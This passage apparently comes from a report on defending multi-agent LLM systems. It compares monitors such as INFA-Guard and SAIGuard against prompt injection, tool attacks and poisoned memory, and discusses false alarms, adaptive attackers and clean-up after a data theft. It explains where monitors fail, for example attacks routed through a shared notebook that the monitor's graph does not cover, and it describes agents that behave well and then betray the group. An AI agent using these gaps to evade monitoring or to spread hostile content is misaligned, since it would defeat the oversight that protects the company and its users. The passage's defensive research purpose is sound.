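If a monitor can only label agents benign or malicious, neither label fits a benign agent that an attacker has infected. To test whether this matters, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, let attackers act for one round and then compared two responses. Two rounds later, the attack success rate was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also dealt with the agents they had infected.

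INFA-Guard estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker and how likely it is to be infected. It uses the agent's latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average over all rounds, because an infected agent should show a change, while an agent that was hostile from the start may not. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of the agent that has the lowest estimated probability of being an attacker. Agents suspected of being infected stay in the team, but a language model rewrites their replies.

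The monitor also uses the rule that an infection must come from a neighbour. If an agent looks infected but none of its neighbours looks suspicious, either the alarm is false or the monitor has missed the neighbour that infected it. INFA-Guard clears the agent if it is more than two links from any known attacker and its estimated probability of infection isn't rising. Otherwise, it labels the most suspicious neighbour as well.

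Zhou and colleagues tested it against prompt injection (with three sets of questions), tool attacks and poisoned memory. The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents in random networks that gave wrong or malicious output after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
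| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tool attack | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard was also compared with AgentSafe, which restricts access to data; two versions of AgentXposed, which questions agents about their intentions; Challenger, which has agents challenge each other's outputs; and Inspector, which adds a reviewing agent. With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard did at least as well as all of them. With Qwen3-235B, AgentSafe did better against tool attacks (0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard).

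INFA-Guard needs little extra computation. Its language-model calls used 7.2% as many input tokens (the units of text that models process) as the agents did, and 9.3% as many output tokens. Inspector used 227% as many input tokens as the agents and 75% as many output tokens, while G-Safeguard made no language-model calls. The paper gives no false-alarm rate.

Part of the improvement may come from having a better model answer the questions. GPT-4o, which rewrote the replies, is stronger than GPT-4o-mini and was instructed to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content. Replacing attackers with copies of honest agents suits a group whose members all answer the same question, but in the team of four, a copy of the coder couldn't do the mailer's job.

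The rule about neighbours fails if the team has a shared notebook. Suppose the web reader writes a hostile entry in the notebook and the mailer reads it, so the orchestrator never handles it. In the graph of messages, the orchestrator is the mailer's only neighbour. If INFA-Guard correctly flagged the web reader and the mailer, it would then flag the honest orchestrator too, because the mailer appears to have been infected by a neighbour. To prevent this, the company would have to include the notebook in the graph.

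### SAIGuard

Both G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard need at least one round of conversation before they can act, and by then an agent may already have sent a secret to a stranger. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, try to estimate what a message would do before anyone receives it. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. It represents each agent by its role, memory, tools and past interactions, and attaches the new message to its intended recipient.
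2. A small graph network estimates how the message would affect agents up to two links away. This doesn't run the agents' own models, so it is a rough forecast of their reactions.
3. A second network, trained only on conversations without attacks, tries to reconstruct the result. It should reconstruct familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly.
4. If the error is too large for any one agent or for the system as a whole, the monitor flags the message.

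The cut-off is

$$\tau = m + 3 \times 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD},$$

where $m$ is the median error in attack-free conversations and MAD is the median distance from $m$. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. Detection stayed stable when Shi and colleagues replaced the 3 with values from 2 to 4. Below that range false alarms increased, and above it the monitor missed more attacks.

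SAIGuard blocks flagged messages from outside the system. If someone has altered a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender write it again, so no agent has to be removed from the team.

Shi and colleagues used eight agents and three attacks at a time. These are the average attack success rates over four network shapes with GPT-4o-mini:

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
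|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The teams also completed 89.8% of their tasks correctly on average, compared with 79.5% under G-Safeguard and 63.8% without a defence. The other four baselines were BlindGuard and three general methods for finding anomalies in graphs. INFA-Guard was not a baseline, so the experiments don't show which of the two newer monitors is better.

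SAIGuard's repairs work best when the agents are honest. In the experiments, when SAIGuard detected hostile instructions in an agent, it replaced them with harmless ones. A company can do this only to agents it controls. Asking the sender to write a message again helps if someone altered the original in transit, but a planted agent would write another hostile message.

The monitor should need little compute to run, since it uses a small embedding model and a two-layer network, but Shi and colleagues don't report how much it needs.

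### How many honest agents would be isolated

In the poisoned-memory tests, SAIGuard caught 99.01% of the harmful messages, and 98.36% of the messages it flagged were harmful. The second figure depends on how common attacks were. If three in every eight messages were harmful, which would match the set-up, SAIGuard would flag about 2,970 of the 3,000 harmful messages in a set of 8,000. It would also flag about 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

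A working company would hope for far fewer attacks. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, then out of every million messages the same monitor would flag about 990 harmful ones and about 9,900 harmless ones. Only 9% of its alarms would be genuine. That may still be acceptable if the sender of a flagged message only has to rewrite it.

It is much less acceptable if the monitor isolates agents. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvoShield*, report that their own monitor wrongly flagged 3.5% to 4.8% of honest agents, and that an earlier one, GUARDIAN, wrongly flagged 6.4% to 9.2%. Take 5% as a plausible rate, and suppose that 10 of 1,000 agents are malicious and the monitor catches 90% of them. The share of flagged agents that are really malicious is

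$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15.$$

The company would isolate nine malicious agents and about 50 honest ones.

Small teams have the same problem. With four honest agents and independent errors, the chance that a single check flags at least one of them is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. If that one is the orchestrator, all work stops. (Warnings in the agents' instructions had a similar cost in the simulated laboratory.)

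A company can reduce the harm by isolating an agent only when the evidence against it is strong. When the evidence is weak, it could hold back one message, ask for a second source or temporarily remove the agent's riskiest permission. Attackers can also exploit severe automatic responses by making an honest agent look suspicious so that the company removes it.

### Attacks that change

INFA-Guard and SAIGuard were tested against attacks built from existing datasets. A real attacker could study the monitor and change tactics, as the adversarial policies did when they learned to beat one particular Go program. In Nasr and colleagues' 2025 tests, human attackers defeated twelve defences. None of these was a graph-based monitor, but the result is a good reason to distrust any defence that has been tested only against attacks designed without it in mind.

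Zhang and colleagues partly address this by letting the attacks change over 100 rounds. For the first 30 rounds, the attacks and the agents' normal behaviour stay the same. Then a new attack variant appears every five rounds while normal behaviour drifts, and the last 30 rounds contain kinds of attack that are new to every monitor. Their monitor learns throughout, quickly about attacks and slowly about normal behaviour, so that an attacker can't easily train it to accept hostile behaviour as normal.

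In the last phase, prompt injection on common-sense questions succeeded 73.8% of the time without a defence, 62.5% with either G-Safeguard or INFA-Guard, and 28.5% with OpenEvoShield. The two older monitors, G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard, detected only 3.5% and 3.1% of the new kinds of attack, while OpenEvoShield detected 61.8%.

The reported decline of the older monitors is less reliable than this comparison. The success rate of attacks against INFA-Guard on those questions supposedly rose from 23.3% in the first phase to 62.5% in the last, but the first-phase figures exactly match those in the INFA-Guard paper, which used different models for the agents. In the same phase, AgentSafe appears to do worse than no defence (55.6% compared with 41.5%), which also suggests that the table mixes results from two set-ups.

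OpenEvoShield also had an advantage because its updates use the true identities of the attackers in each round, which a company would rarely know in time. Although the attacks change, nobody tailored them to each monitor, and Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

A proper adaptive test would give an attacker the monitor's design and a fixed budget, let the attacker practise, and report the best attack found. The monitor also needs protection. Yang and colleagues point out that central control improves visibility but makes a failure of the controlling component more damaging.

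### Cleaning up after the calculator

Yang and colleagues warn that removing a detected malicious agent or blocking a hostile page contains the attack without repairing the system, because the attack's effects may survive in memory (as Ahn and Chang's false note did), files, credentials, delegated permissions and newly created agents.

The calculator attack on the team of four shows what a repair would involve. Suppose that on Monday the coder ran the calculator that the web reader had saved in the notebook, and the attacker received the project folder, which contained a password. The orchestrator made a note to use the calculator again, and on Tuesday the coder created a helper agent with access to the same folder. The company discovered the attack on Wednesday.

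Suppose also that the company has since added provenance records, which show the author of every entry, file, message and agent and what went into it. An investigator starts from the courier's page and lists everything made from it, then everything made from those things, and so on until the list stops growing.

| What the records lead to | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator in the notebook | Remove it, keeping a copy as evidence | Any copies outside the records |
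| The orchestrator's note to use it again | Delete it | Work already done on its advice |
| The project folder | Restore it from a clean copy | The attacker still has the customers' details |
| The password in the folder | Cancel it and issue another | Whatever the attacker did with it before Wednesday |
| The helper agent | Stop it, cancel its access and trace its own output | Any messages it sent outside the company |
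| The three totals | Recalculate them using a rate confirmed by the courier | |
| The email to accounts | Send a correction | Any decision the colleague has already made |

The company should pause the agents and cancel the password before it starts cleaning up. If it deletes the note while the agents are still running, an agent that has already read the note may write it back.

A search of the records can flag too much work. Every plan the orchestrator made on Tuesday may have drawn on a notebook that contained the hostile entry, so a strict search would flag all of that day's work. The company could restore everything to Sunday's version, but it would lose two days of legitimate work. It could instead rerun each suspect task without the entry and keep the results that don't change.

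The records can also be incomplete. The calculator ran with the coder's permissions, so it may have changed files without leaving a record, or changed the records themselves if they were on the same computer. The safest repair is to rebuild that computer from a copy made before Monday. Jing and colleagues judge that damage is much harder to undo in a network of agents with shared memory than in a single agent.

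Finally, the company has to check that the repair worked. It could give the repaired team and a freshly installed one the same set of tasks, including the courier task, and compare how often each fails. A higher failure rate in the repaired team would suggest that something hostile remains.

Yang and colleagues report that researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Of the 20 evaluations in their survey that recorded full traces, only one, Agent-BOM, produced an explicit graph of which events depended on which. An investigator would need such a graph to repair the damage.

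### Five questions for a defence

Yang and colleagues propose five questions about any defence: which attack path it interrupts, what it can observe, when it can intervene and what it can change, whom and what it must trust, and what the company can still recover if the defence fails. The table applies these questions to the defences in this section.

| Question | Reputation score | INFA-Guard | SAIGuard |
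|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Repeated bad work under one identity | Spread from agent to agent through messages | A harmful message on its way to an agent |
| Observation | Outcomes that somebody has checked | The agents' messages and replies | Incoming messages and the agents' roles, tools, memory and history |
| Intervention | Gives the agent less work in future | Replaces attackers and rewrites infected replies after a round | Blocks the message or has the sender rewrite it before delivery |
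| Trust | Lasting identities and honest checks | Training examples that resemble the real attack, and a complete graph | Clean training data, stable normal behaviour and honest senders |
| Recovery | None | Repairs current replies but not saved files | None for messages it misses |

None of the three would undo the theft of the project folder. SAIGuard might have prevented it by stopping the web reader's report, but the calculator was also in the notebook, where a monitor that checked only messages would have missed it. Yang and colleagues make the general point that blocking one step doesn't protect a system if another route leads to the same harm.

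The questions also show which defences complement each other. A limit on the coder's permissions would have stopped the program even if no monitor had recognised the report as hostile. The labels used in information-flow control could also supply the provenance records for a clean-up, if an attacker can't alter them. Adding a second monitor that reads the same messages and learned from the same examples as the first would help much less, because an attack that gets past one will often get past the other.

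### Why success rates can't be compared

Defences can't be reliably ranked by the attack success rates in their papers, because results for the same defence can differ widely between papers. In tests with GPT-4o-mini agents and poisoned memory based on the same research, the attack success rate against teams defended by G-Safeguard was 18.0% in the INFA-Guard paper and 39.7% in the SAIGuard paper. The rates for undefended teams also differed, at 38.3% and 51.2% respectively.

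One reason is that Zhou and colleagues count the share of agents that misbehave, while Shi and colleagues mostly count whether the attack succeeded against the system in a given task and round. If one of four agents misbehaves in every run, the rate is 25% per agent and 100% per run. The network shapes and attack details also differed, so the difference in counting may not explain the whole gap.

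Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations they examined calculated an attack success rate, but with different units and conditions for success. They conclude that the values can't be compared, ranked or averaged unless the definitions match. Even within one study, a single rate for the whole attack doesn't show whether the defence stopped an attack at the point of entry or caught it in a final check after it had passed through several agents.

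They recommend that researchers name the unit, define what counts as success, and report ordinary task performance separately. For claims about spread, they also recommend reporting each stage separately. Evaluations often omit basic facts about the set-up too. Only 18 of the 44 state exactly how many agents took part, and 32 give information about the models.

### Evaluations with a fixed membership

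Of the 44 evaluations, 42 used a set of agents fixed before the run began. The other two let agents create a limited number of new agents, all under a single administrator. Yang and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks provide little evidence about how agents should join a system, how trust in them should change, or how to withdraw their access.

Using a fixed set of agents makes experiments easier to control and is realistic for a company that runs its own four agents. But the main weakness of a reputation score is that an agent can leave and return under another name, which these tests don't allow. Most of them also can't show whether a clean-up finds the agents that an attacker created during the attack.

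Yang and colleagues would like to see tests in which different organisations run the agents, information persists between tasks, and members join and leave during the run. Such a test could include an agent that behaves well for weeks, betrays the group, loses its access and applies again under a new name.
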